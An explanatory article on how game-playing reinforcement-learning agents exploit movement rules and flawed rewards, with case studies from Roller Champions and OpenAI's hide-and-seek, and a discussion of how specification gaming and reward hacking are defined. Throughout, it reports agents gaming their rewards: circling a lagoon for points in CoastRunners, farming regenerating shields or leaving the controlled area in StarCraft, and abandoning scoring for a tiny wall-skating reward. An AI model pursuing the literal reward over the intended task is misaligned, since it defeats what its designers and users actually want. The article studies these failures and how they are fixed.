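# How game-playing AI agents exploit movement rules, and how the exploits are found and fixed

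## How game agents learn and what counts as a movement exploit

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. Game studios and research laboratories train agents this way to play video games, sometimes as opponents or stand-ins for human players, and sometimes to test a game in development. Many of these agents win through movements that the game's designers never planned. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes two examples from a roller-skating sports game. Agents used a dodge to reverse direction, and whole teams skated together to collect a speed bonus.

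A movement exploit is a use of a game's movement rules that gives an advantage the designers did not intend. The fault may be in the game or in the training setup, and each needs a different fix. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how agents learn and how a game calculates where everything is.

### The training loop

The program that observes the game and chooses actions is the *agent*. Everything it deals with (the arena, the ball, the opponents, the physics code) is the *environment*. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, describes their interaction as a loop. The agent receives an *observation*, a list of numbers that describes some or all of the game's current state. For three-a-side matches of Roller Champions, Ubisoft's team used 78 numbers, including the relative position and speed of the ball and whether another player was in the air. The agent then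 picks an *action*, which may be an option from a fixed list (dash, dodge, jump) or a continuous quantity such as the tilt of a controller stick. The game advances, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number, and the loop starts again.

The *policy* is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. In modern game agents it is usually a neural network, and it often outputs a probability for each possible action. Before training, these probabilities are more or less arbitrary, so the agent moves aimlessly. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more probable.

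One stretch of play from a starting state to an end condition is an *episode*. It need not be a whole match. Iskander and colleagues ended theirs after a single goal, which took about 30 seconds early in training and about 15 once the agents could score. Training tries to raise the total reward, or *return*, and usually counts later rewards for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

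Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 0.37 to the return. Since both the game and the policy can involve chance, training raises the average return over all the ways play might go. The formula includes style, fair play or the designer's intent only if someone has written them into $r_t$.

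An agent rewarded only for winning may be rewarded too rarely to learn. In Roller Champions, a team must carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it can score, and an agent that moves at random will hardly ever manage it. Designers therefore often add *shaping rewards*, which speed up learning by rewarding intermediate behaviour. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained a forward to score against the computer-controlled goalie in Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26, rewarding it for goals and for getting the puck closer to the net.

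Agents that compete with others often train by *self-play*, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes its use in a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI and points out that it always supplies opponents of a suitable level. Self-play also produces an arms race, because once one side has a winning trick, the other side's training favours anything that counters it. A trick that lasts through a long run of self-play has therefore worked against opponents that trained to counter it.

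Two training algorithms come up repeatedly. Ubisoft and OpenAI both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes well-rewarded actions more probable in cautious steps. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), it clips the training objective so that changing an action's probability too far in a single update brings no extra benefit. Electronic Arts used soft actor-critic, which trains one network to act and others to estimate future reward. It reuses data from past play and, according to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), favours policies that stay partly random, so that the agent keeps exploring. Sony AI's racing agent uses a variant that the Gran Turismo website calls Quantile-Regression Soft Actor-Critic. All of these methods involve chance, both in the network's starting values and in the game itself. A number called the *seed* fixes the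 random choices, and two runs with different seeds may arrive at different tricks.

### How a game computes movement

A game world does not move smoothly. Its code computes positions in small jumps. Unity, the engine on which Ubisoft built Roller Champions, updates its physics at a fixed interval that is separate from the rate at which it draws the picture; Unity's *Fixed updates* gives accuracy and consistency as the reason. The default interval, according to Unity's *Set fixed timestep to optimize physics simulation frequency*, is 0.02 seconds, which makes 50 updates a second. In simplified form, each update changes an object's velocity $v$ and then its position $x$:

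$$v \leftarrow v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad x \leftarrow x + v\,\Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the interval and $a$ is the acceleration that comes from the player's input, gravity and any other forces. The game's own mechanics interfere with this arithmetic. A jump adds an upward push, and a dash may simply overwrite the velocity with a new one.

Unity's default collision detection checks for contact once per physics step, so it can miss a collision that happens between steps. An object travelling at 40 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in one default step, so a small one can be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next. For fast objects, developers can use continuous detection instead. One version, which Unity calls sweep-based, projects the object forward along its path, computes the time of impact and moves the object only that far. This takes more computing time, and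 Unity describes continuous detection as a safety net that does not always give physically accurate results.

Game physics is an approximation, and in some situations it produces motion that would not look sensible to a person. The code applies the same arithmetic in those situations as in any other, and an agent in training has no other physics to compare it with.

Agents rarely choose an action at every update. The number of updates between two choices is the *decision interval*; in Unity's toolkit for training agents, a setting of 5 means one decision every five steps. Ubisoft's agents decided every 15 physics updates, or every 0.3 seconds if the game kept the engine's default update rate. The team chose an interval slightly longer than certain player actions so that agents could chain them into combinations. Fuchs and colleagues let their hockey player act only every five frames and smoothed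 its stick movements so that a human could carry out its strategies. An agent with a long interval will miss exploits that need split-second timing, while one with a very short interval may find exploits that no human could perform.

### Flawed rewards and flawed rules

This kind of surprise is usually called specification gaming, a term that comes from a group at DeepMind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the paper's examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm flipped it upside down, which raised the bottom face.

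In a video game, what the designer wants can differ from what the rules allow and from what the agent is rewarded for. If the agent is rewarded for something other than what the designer wants, it can collect a high return and still fail at the task, which is the result of a *flawed reward*. If the agent is rewarded for the right thing, such as winning the match, but the rules allow a way to win that the designer didn't intend, an agent that wins this way is exploiting a *flawed rule*, whether that rule is a written mechanic or physics code.

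*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, makes nearly the same distinction and gives a remedy for each case. If the reward is flawed, developers generally have to change what the agent is rewarded for. If the environment has too few constraints, they have to fix the bug or enforce a limit they had left unstated. An older scheme in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) also has three levels: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective actually built in) and the revealed specification (what the system does). This scheme suits rewards well but has no separate level for the rules of the game, where most movement exploits arise.

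The standard example of a flawed reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

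Circling the lagoon outscores finishing the race if play goes on long enough. Suppose a clean race passes $n$ targets worth one point each and then ends, while the lagoon's three targets come back every $k$ steps. After $T$ steps of circling, the boat has about $3T/k$ points, which exceeds $n$ once $T > nk/3$. Dharna and colleagues report the same pattern in a combat exercise built on the strategy game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents repeatedly let them recover and shot them down again when they could have destroyed the enemy.

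Odd behaviour alone does not prove that a reward is flawed, because the agent may have trained badly. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, offers a stricter test: the reward as written must make the unwanted behaviour optimal. In its example, an agent can end an episode by entering a pit. When the pit's reward was +5, the agent entered it even though a better policy existed. At +20, well above the threshold of about 7.8, entering the pit was the best policy, and training led to it with all ten seeds. The two agents' behaviour looked identical. The boat example seems to meet this test, because OpenAI reports that circling earned more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, a kind that can change which policy is best unless it has a mathematical form called potential-based.

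An agent can also exploit the movement rules and truly win. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the seekers earned +1 when any hider was in view and −1 when all were hidden, a reward that closely matches the goal of the game. Late in training, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues trace this to the movement code, which let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground. Nobody had planned for box-riding, but it earned reward because it let the seekers see the hiders.

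The two faults are sometimes hard to tell apart. Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have gone in circles forever on a track without the lagoon, so the game's layout also contributed. They also describe StarCraft agents that ran outside the area where the training software controlled them, which let the game's built-in AI take over and win the fights. This anecdote appears in the chapter on environments because the developers changed the boundary code. Dharna and colleagues write that they would have filed it under flawed rewards if the developers had added a penalty to the reward instead.

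That is a strange way to sort causes, because the cause then depends on the fix. It seems better to ask whether the agent achieved what the reward stood for. The box-riding seekers achieved it, while the boat did not. The StarCraft agents are still hard to classify, because their side won but the researchers had wanted them to learn to fight.

### Does a real win count as specification gaming?

Researchers use the term differently. Krakovna and colleagues use it broadly. They include the training environment as well as the reward in the task specification, and they count exploiting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the problem to a false assumption about the simulator's physics, which the designer may not have realized they were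 making. Others take a similar view. Rudner and Toner list the looping boat and the box-riding seekers together, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts bugs in training environments as subtle misspecifications of the reward.

Other definitions are narrower, though they are for the related term "reward hacking", which many writers treat as a synonym. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) ties it to loopholes "in the process determining the reward". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ties it to a loophole in the reward function and lists simulator bugs as a separate kind of failure. Box-riding fits these definitions poorly, because the process that determined the reward only checked whether a seeker could see a hider, and it did so correctly. On this view, an agent that wins under the written rules has done what its designers asked, and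 designers who dislike how it won should change the rules.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, lends this some support by saying that, from the agent's point of view, a bug is "simply how the environment works" and exploiting it is a valid strategy. But it also discusses glitches that win video games as part of reward hacking, so it hardly takes the narrow view. The 2018 definition could also include box-riding, since it covers rewards that wrongly favour "undesired behavior", and a studio might well describe box-riding that way.

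A formal definition helps to find the crux. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, the one that the agent trains on, with a true reward that captures what people want. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

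In words, a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement and is in fact a loss. For the boat, let $\pi$ be ordinary racing and $\pi'$ be circling: the score goes up and the race goes unfinished. (The condition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may act at random, two rewards escape it only if they rank policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies.)

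Whether box-riding counts as a hack depends on how $J_{\text{true}}$ is defined. If the true goal is to find the hiders, riding a box raises both the proxy and the true return, so it is not a hack. If the true goal is to find them by means that a person would recognise as hide-and-seek, riding raises the proxy but lowers the true return. The mathematics doesn't determine which goal is the true one, so somebody has to state whether the manner of winning was part of it.

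That answer depends on what the game is for. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that, for a researcher testing a learning algorithm, it does not matter whether the agent used a loophole, and that finding one is even a good sign. But for a studio, the way people move and win is the product it sells, so the broad definition seems right for most purposes. Under either definition, if a flawed rule stays in the game, a penalty in the agent's reward will only hide it, because the agent stops using the movement while human players remain free to find it.

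The terminology is also still shifting. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper on language models, associates "reward hacking" with training and studies "specification gaming" in systems already in use.

### Bugs, exploits and accepted techniques

A *bug* is code that does something other than what its programmers meant, such as a wall that lets a fast object through. Many bugs are no use to anyone. An *exploit* is something a player or agent does with the game, and it may not involve a bug. For example, a speed bonus can work as written and still be so strong that it spoils the game. An *accepted advanced technique* can look just like an exploit on screen. It gives skilled players an edge, and the designers may never have thought of it, but the studio leaves it in because it makes the game better, or at least no worse.

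Iskander and colleagues at Ubisoft roughly sort their agents' habits into those that matched the designers' intent and those that were exploits or "off-brand uses of game mechanics". For example, they report without complaint that when opponents stood between the ball carrier and a teammate, an agent would sometimes bounce the ball off the arena wall instead of using the automatic pass.

The physics and the reward don't distinguish an exploit from a legitimate solution. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it win the game at the other. They admit that they have no objective way to separate the good solutions from the bad. The people responsible for the game therefore have to decide, whether they are researchers in a laboratory or developers and playtesters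 at a studio.

In the NHL 26 project described by Fuchs and colleagues, a playtester judges whether a scoring strategy is an unwanted exploit or a desired way to score. If it is an exploit, the developers have to improve the goalie. If it is desired, the goalie stays as it is, and someone has to change the agent's reward so that training avoids that strategy and finds a new one. Fuchs and colleagues note that exploits differ so much from one another that they are difficult to define before anyone has seen them.

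## Roller Champions: a dodge that reversed direction and a speed bonus for following teammates

Iskander and colleagues wanted computer-controlled skaters that could replace a player whose connection had dropped, or fill the rink in a practice mode. They were not looking for exploits, and they write that helping to balance the game was not one of their key goals, but their agents found exploits anyway. Ubisoft was still developing the game, and the team could train a new model within one to four days of a rule change, so they saw both how agents exploited a rule and how later agents played after the rule changed.

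### The rink and the scoring

Two teams of three skate around an oval arena with sloping walls. According to Ubisoft's *Roller Champions Game Guide* (2020), a team has to take the ball through four checkpoints to open the goal. A goal is worth 1 point after one lap, 3 after two, and 5 after three, which wins the match immediately. Otherwise a match lasts seven minutes. Trying for another lap is risky because a team that loses the ball can lose all its laps and checkpoints.

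The checkpoints count only in counter-clockwise order, but skating the other way is legal. Two of the game's designers write in Ubisoft's *Dev Blog* (2020) that some teams may choose to go the opposite way to get past the defence. Turning around was therefore a normal part of play, and a skater who could do it quickly had an advantage.

Turning was hard because the skaters are fast. *How to go faster in Roller Champions*, a guide by the gaming-hardware brand HyperX to Ubisoft's 2019 E3 demo, puts ordinary skating at about 30 km/h. A lone skater could hold 70 to 80 km/h by "pumping", which meant climbing the walls and crouching on the way down.

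### What the agents could do and what they earned

Ubisoft trained its agents with PPO in self-play, using Unity's machine-learning toolkit. The policy network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons, with a little under 600,000 weights for three-a-side play. It had to be small to run inside a live match without slowing the game. The team left the time and the score out of the agents' observations so that one model could work in game modes with different end conditions.

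Every 15 physics updates, each agent chose an action and a direction. The actions were accelerate, pump, brake, throw, pass, call for a pass, dash, dodge and jump. Four directions followed the shape of the arena: clockwise, anti-clockwise, up the inner wall and up the outer wall. The other seven pointed at either teammate, any of the three opponents, the ball or the goal. The team had first tried ordinary two-dimensional coordinates, but the agents took impractically long to learn the game that way. Some actions chained into combination moves. Two dashes made a Dive, a dash and a jump made an Uppercut, and a dodge followed by a dash made a Dodge Dive.

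The system removed impossible actions before the agent chose what to do, a technique called *action masking*. For example, it masked moves that were still recharging and targets outside the agent's line of sight. Without masking, an agent can press a button that has no effect, receive a reward just afterward, and learn to associate the two, an error researchers call superstition. Iskander and colleagues found masking essential. Before they added it, training was unstable, and agents ended up doing nothing if the rewards included penalties.

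Passing a checkpoint earned a reward of 0.05 times the checkpoint's index, and scoring earned 2 for each point. If the index runs from 1 to 4, a lap earns 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.50, while a goal earns 2 after one lap, 6 after two and 10 after three. All three teammates received the same reward.

When one team earned a reward, the other could receive a penalty, and the size of the penalty strongly affected how the agents played. When the penalty equaled the reward, they played cautiously and never went for multi-point goals. When it was half the reward, they often went for these goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score multi-point goals very quickly but took longer to learn to defend. Removing the penalty also created a risk that the two teams would cooperate, since neither lost anything when the other scored. The researchers found self-play useful in preventing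 this.

For training, Ubisoft ran 3 to 15 copies of the game at once, without graphics or networking and faster than normal. The speed-up did not change how skaters moved, because the game's logic runs in fixed physics updates however fast the clock runs. Tricks that worked in training therefore also worked in the real game.

### The Dodge

In an early version of the game, the Dodge changed the skater's direction sharply. According to Iskander and colleagues, such a turn was difficult to make with the normal controls. Agents used the Dodge to switch back and forth between clockwise and anti-clockwise skating, often at the goal line, where checkpoint 1 is.

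An agent carrying the ball skated clockwise to the goal line, which took it through checkpoint 1. Checkpoint 2 was now behind it, because the checkpoints run anti-clockwise. A skater using the normal controls would have had to slow down, turn and build up speed again while opponents closed in. The agent dodged instead, came out of the move heading anti-clockwise and went on to checkpoint 2. Iskander and colleagues do not explain why agents reached the line clockwise. One likely reason is that a team that wins the ball between checkpoints 1 and 2 has to start again from checkpoint 1, and the nearest way there is clockwise.

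An agent could easily find this trick by chance. Nine actions and eleven directions make 99 pairs, and an early 30-second episode contains about 100 decisions if the game used Unity's default update rate. An untrained agent that picked pairs uniformly at random would therefore combine the Dodge with the anti-clockwise direction about once per episode. Choosing a direction only rotated the agent without cancelling its momentum, but the Dodge changed its path.

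Training then favoured the trick because it saved time. Suppose a skater travels at 70 km/h, or about 19 metres per second, and can brake and accelerate at 10 metres per second squared (an invented but plausible figure). A full reversal takes about 3.9 seconds, or 13 decisions. If the value of later rewards is multiplied by 0.99 for each decision of delay, the reversal reduces it by roughly a tenth, and the slow skater is also easier to tackle. An agent that could reverse within one or two decisions would avoid most of that loss.

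The flaw was in the rule for the Dodge. The agent earned its checkpoint reward by passing checkpoints, which a team has to do to score. Lowering that reward would not have removed the advantage, since a quick turn also helps a player reach the goal sooner. Ubisoft changed the Dodge so that the player side-stepped while continuing in the same direction. A ball carrier could still avoid a tackle but could no longer use the move to turn around quickly.

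The evidence for this exploit is fairly good, because anyone watching could see what the agents did. Iskander and colleagues include a picture in which an orange trail behind the skater shows the sharp turn. They do not report how often the agents reversed this way or how much it helped them win. They say that Ubisoft changed the move, but not that the agents prompted the redesign.

Ubisoft could also have learned about the problem from human players. After a closed test of an early version, it announced a series of private workshops in which it would adjust the game's mechanics while listening to players. Players also already knew that the Dodge was good for turning. HyperX's guide to the 2019 demo recommends using the shared tackle and dodge button to change direction quickly and cut the corners at the ends of the arena. The agents were therefore probably not the first to discover this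 use of the Dodge, although the guide doesn't mention reversing at the goal line. The guide also makes it less likely that the sharp turn was an oddity of the training setup, because people could do something similar with a controller.

### The Draft

The second exploit used the Draft, a mechanic that gave a skater extra speed for following another, like slipstreaming in motor racing. When earlier models controlled a team, all its players tended to skate together throughout the match. Iskander and colleagues suspected that the Draft was too strong. Ubisoft weakened it, and later agents seldom skated as a group.

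In a 2020 blog post, Ubisoft encouraged players to draft behind teammates and opponents for speed. But it also advised a team with the ball to spread out and cover more ground, and the *Game Guide* stressed covering the arena. A team that always skates in a pack of three goes against that advice. If the Draft caused the pack, the bonus was working as written but was worth too much compared with good positioning.

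The speeds in the 2019 demo make this plausible. HyperX reported that three teammates who drafted together could exceed 100 km/h without using the walls, compared with 70 to 80 km/h for a lone skater who pumped well. A team travelling at 100 km/h covers a lap in a quarter less time than one at 75. With the same assumed discount of 0.99, scoring after 75 decisions instead of 100 raises the goal's present value by about 29 percent. But a pack has nobody waiting further along the rink for a pass and nobody guarding the goal if it loses the ball. Whether the pack wins more matches depends on which effect is larger, which can't be determined from the demo's speeds alone.

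In the main text, Iskander and colleagues call the link between the Draft and the pack a speculation, but in a caption they state more confidently that the agents exploited the mechanic. The paper contains no *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component and leaves everything else the same. It also doesn't report the size of the nerf or how far apart teammates skated before and after it.

Even without a nerf, the teams would have spread out if the newer models had trained for longer than the older ones. Iskander and colleagues report that after 12 million training steps, agents had a strong tendency to clump together in one spot of the arena. By 20 million steps they were using the whole arena, and coordinated play appeared at around 30 million. Training took about an hour per million steps, so a clumped team could become a coordinated one in less than a day.

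The list of directions could have encouraged bunching too, because three agents that all choose the direction "ball" will meet at the ball even without a speed bonus. The list also made drafting easy to discover, since an agent that accelerated towards a teammate who was skating away would soon be in that teammate's wake.

The two kinds of bunching seem slightly different, since poorly trained agents gathered in one spot, while the packs in the earlier models skated together for the whole match. This difference and the speeds from the demo favour the Draft explanation. But Ubisoft kept changing the game during these months, and the team also changed its training system, so comparing older and newer models cannot isolate one cause. A proper test would train two sets of agents for the same number of steps, over several seeds, with the Draft bonus as the only difference, and measure the distance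 between teammates. Until someone does that, the Draft is a probable exploit, with weaker evidence than the Dodge.

The later agents played more like the team the designers had described. In one common pattern, a skater took the ball through checkpoints 1 and 2 and passed to a teammate waiting at checkpoint 3. The first skater then went back to the goal to call for a pass and start another lap, or to keep opponents away from the carrier. Defenders waited at the goal or at checkpoint 3, where they could intercept the pass or tackle whoever received it.

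### Counting actions to find a weak move

Iskander and colleagues also plotted how often agents used each action during training. A move that agents use more and more may be too strong, and one they abandon may be too weak. Agents made good use of the Dodge, the Uppercut and the Dive, but after about 30 million steps they almost never performed the Dodge Dive. The team concluded that this combination was underpowered. They suggested that this was because these combinations make the skater tumble, which may be a bigger disadvantage when the skater is holding the ball, as it is in a Dodge Dive.

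Only one of the six players can hold the ball at a time, so agents have fewer chances to perform a Dodge Dive than a move open to everyone, and the Dodge Dive would appear less often even if the moves were equally useful. That might explain a low count, but it doesn't easily explain a count that falls almost to zero while agents keep dodging. The team's interpretation is probably right for these agents. Human players can time a dash more finely than once every 15 updates, so they might still find a use for the move.

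The graphs are less informative about moves that are too strong. Heavy use of the old Dodge would have looked the same whether agents were avoiding tackles or reversing at the goal line, so someone had to watch the skaters to notice the reversal.

### The reward for wall skating

The project also used a flawed reward. The team wanted agents to skate on the arena's walls, as human players do, and added a small reward for it. Only the ball carrier could earn this reward, and only while its skates were on the wall. The reward rose with height to a maximum of 0.003 at the top of the wall, compared with 2 for a one-point goal. Even so, the agents quickly unlearned scoring and collected the wall reward instead. Iskander and colleagues describe the training as technically successful because the agents maximized their reward, although the agents had stopped playing the game.

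Some arithmetic shows how so small a reward could do this. Iskander and colleagues do not give the discount factor or say how often the game paid the reward, so assume a discount of 0.99 per decision and one payment per decision. An agent that stays at the top of the wall forever then collects

$$0.003 + 0.003(0.99) + 0.003(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.003}{1 - 0.99} = 0.3$$

A one-point goal 100 decisions away, about 30 seconds of play, is worth $2 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.73$ now. If the agent's chance of scoring is $p$, going for the goal is worth $0.73p$. When $p$ is below about 0.41, this is less than 0.3, and the agent does better on the wall.

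Few agents would reach that threshold, because a beginner almost never scores and, in self-play, even a skilled agent faces opponents as good as itself. Scoring also ended the episode, so the agent could collect no more reward from the wall. Once agents begin to stay on the wall, they get less practice at scoring, which lowers $p$ further.

The exact threshold depends on the assumptions, as the following variations show. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

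| Assumption | Value of wall skating | Value of a certain goal | Chance of scoring needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One payment per decision, discount 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 41% |
| A successful attack also earns the four checkpoint rewards, evenly spaced | 0.30 | 1.01 | 30% |
| The wall skater loses the ball after 100 decisions | 0.19 | 0.73 | 26% |
| Discount 0.995 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 50% |
| One payment per physics update | 4.50 | 0.73 | Impossible |

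If the game gave the reward at every physics update, the agent would receive it 15 times per decision, and the total would be worth more than even a guaranteed goal. Under the other assumptions, a good enough agent should prefer to score, but agents in training may never become good enough.

The team had the same problem when it tried to encourage cooperation with a reward for passing. In both cases, removing the extra reward produced the behaviour it wanted. Agents rewarded only for checkpoints and goals learned to coordinate their passes. They also skated on the walls to get away from opponents, and came down when this no longer helped them win.

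A potential-based reward could have prevented the endless wall skating. It would reward the agent for climbing and take that reward back when it came down, so staying on the wall would add nothing. But such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so it would not have made agents skate on walls for style either. To get a style that doesn't help the agent win, a designer has to make the style reward large enough that the agent gives up some wins for it, and the table shows how hard it is to guess the right size.

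### After the release

Ubisoft released Roller Champions in May 2022, more than a year later than planned. The first season's patch notes, in Ubisoft's *Dev Blog* (2022), describe a Dodge animation that had returned to a style like the early alpha test's, with the skater rolling left or right around an opponent. This is consistent with the side-step of 2020, but the notes present the change as a visual update and do not mention whether a player could use the move to turn around.

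The Draft was still strong in the released game, even after the nerf. HyperX's guide *Roller Champions tips and tricks to step up your skate game* calls the speed boost significant and tells players that they will almost always catch someone ahead of them. It gives no figures, so the boost can't be compared with the 100 km/h packs of the demo.

In the released game, a player could also skate up behind a teammate, grab on and trigger a burst of speed or a very high jump. The first-season patch notes mention "team-move spam" that players had produced in an earlier test. Ubisoft fixed this by making the interaction between teammates fail some of the time. Human players had relied too much on a speed bonus for cooperation, as the AI agents had earlier.

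The largest movement exploit after release, *wall-stalling*, also came from human players. A player stayed high on the wall by repeatedly passing the ball to themselves and using the Uppercut to maintain height. This ended only when an opponent tackled the player, or when the player made a mistake or chose to shoot or pass. In a November entry, Ubisoft's *Dev Blog* (2022) acknowledged that the technique took skill but objected that nothing was happening for the other five players or anyone watching. The game already weakened an Uppercut used too soon after the previous one. Ubisoft extended that window from 2.25 to 3 seconds, which forced stallers back to the ground.

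Players had also used wall-stalling to guard the goal, moving back and forth through it, and the fix largely removed this defence. Ubisoft had expected and accepted this effect. It admitted that defending had suffered and promised other changes to help.

Iskander and colleagues do not mention wall-stalling among their agents' habits. That is weak evidence that agents would have missed it, because the rules had changed in the meantime. For example, the Uppercut had become a separate move with its own button. The agents' controls may also have mattered, since they could act only once every 15 updates and their throws had a fixed distance, which could have made it hard to keep passing to themselves.

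Patch notes from Ubisoft (2022) list fixes for two smaller movement faults that appeared later. Players could get a burst of speed by hitting a wall while holding a decorative pose in the air, and computer-controlled players tried to climb the walls after scoring a goal. Ubisoft did not identify these bots as the agents that Iskander and colleagues had trained. Each training episode for those agents ended with a goal, so they never learned what to do after one. If the bots were those agents, this may explain why they tried to climb the walls.

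The game did not keep its audience. During the game's Disco Fever season, Ubisoft denied that it was about to cancel it, as Video Games Chronicle's *Ubisoft has denied claims it's planning to cancel Roller Champions* reported. A year later, Ubisoft's *The Future of Roller Champions* (2023) announced the end of seasonal content and core gameplay updates, citing the level of activity in the game, but the company kept the servers running. GameCharts' *Roller Champions™* shows an average of 38 players at a time on Steam in December 2022 and 6 in May 2026, not counting players on consoles or Ubisoft's own store. Because the gameplay updates ended, the Dodge and the Draft have probably not changed since the summer of 2023.

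## Hide-and-seek: riding boxes and leaving the arena

In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps, to see whether competition alone would lead them to use tools. Competition did lead to tool use, but the agents also found movements that nobody had planned, including the box-riding described earlier, which OpenAI called *box surfing*. The experiment is still useful seven years later, even though much stronger agents now exist, because Baker and colleagues recorded when each strategy appeared, how the other team countered it and how simple measurements of play changed during training.

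### The game

Each team has one to three agents. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and some fixed walls, and its layout changes from episode to episode. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot act and nobody earns a reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. In each of the other 144 steps, the seekers earn the +1 or −1 for visibility described earlier, and the hiders earn the opposite. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp. Before any discounting, a hider's total visibility reward for an episode ranges from −144, if its team is always in view, to 144, if its team stays out of sight throughout.

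The agents are spheres that can move, grab objects and lock them, and they can combine these actions in a single step. They move by applying a horizontal force to themselves and turning. Grabbing binds an agent to the closest object until the agent lets go. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. Agents can grab or lock only objects that are nearby and in front of them. They can't jump, so they get over walls by running up ramps.

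### Six stages

Six strategies appeared during self-play, each in response to the one before:

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---:|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into the forts | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
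| Locking the boxes before building a fort | Hiders | 458 million |

The figures are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. Elsewhere in their paper, Baker and colleagues say ramp defence appeared at 132 million episodes.

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes later, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages had taken together. If OpenAI had stopped training when play seemed to have settled, it would not have learned that its game allowed surfing.

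Surfing probably took so long for two reasons. While the ramps were unlocked, a seeker could drag one to the fort, so it had little to gain from a more complicated route. Surfing also requires a long sequence of actions. The seeker has to fetch a box, bring it to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box, grab it and ride it to the fort, and the reward comes only when it sees a hider. In Roller Champions, by contrast, an agent could discover the reversing Dodge with a single choice.

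Surfing also depended on the layout and the scale of training. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of the game with different amounts of randomness. All three versions with randomly placed walls produced six stages, even when each team had only one agent. None of the four versions without walls got past ramp defence, and three of them produced only two stages. When the researchers cut the data in each training update to a quarter or less of the usual amount, agents never reached ramp defence. A smaller experiment, or one on a single simple map, could have finished without revealing the exploit.

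### Why the box moves with its rider

A person standing on a crate can't slide it across the floor by pushing with their feet. The crate pushes the person forwards, but the person pushes the crate backwards just as hard. If an agent of mass $m$ holds on to a box of mass $M$, and both move at velocity $v$, the two forces cancel:

$$(m+M)\frac{dv}{dt} = F - F = 0$$

In OpenAI's game, the move action applies the force $F$ to the agent, and nothing receives the opposite push. With $f$ for the friction between the box and the floor, the equation becomes

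$$(m+M)\frac{dv}{dt} = F - f$$

so agent and box speed up together whenever $F$ is greater than $f$. Grabbing is essential to this. Without it, an agent that pushed itself along would tend to slide off the edge of the box.

The shortcut is harmless as long as agents stay on the floor, because the floor doesn't move and the missing backward push on it goes unnoticed. The error shows only when an agent stands on something movable and holds on to it, which the designers had not foreseen. Bowen Baker, who led the project, told Quanta Magazine that the team was "definitely surprised" by box surfing.

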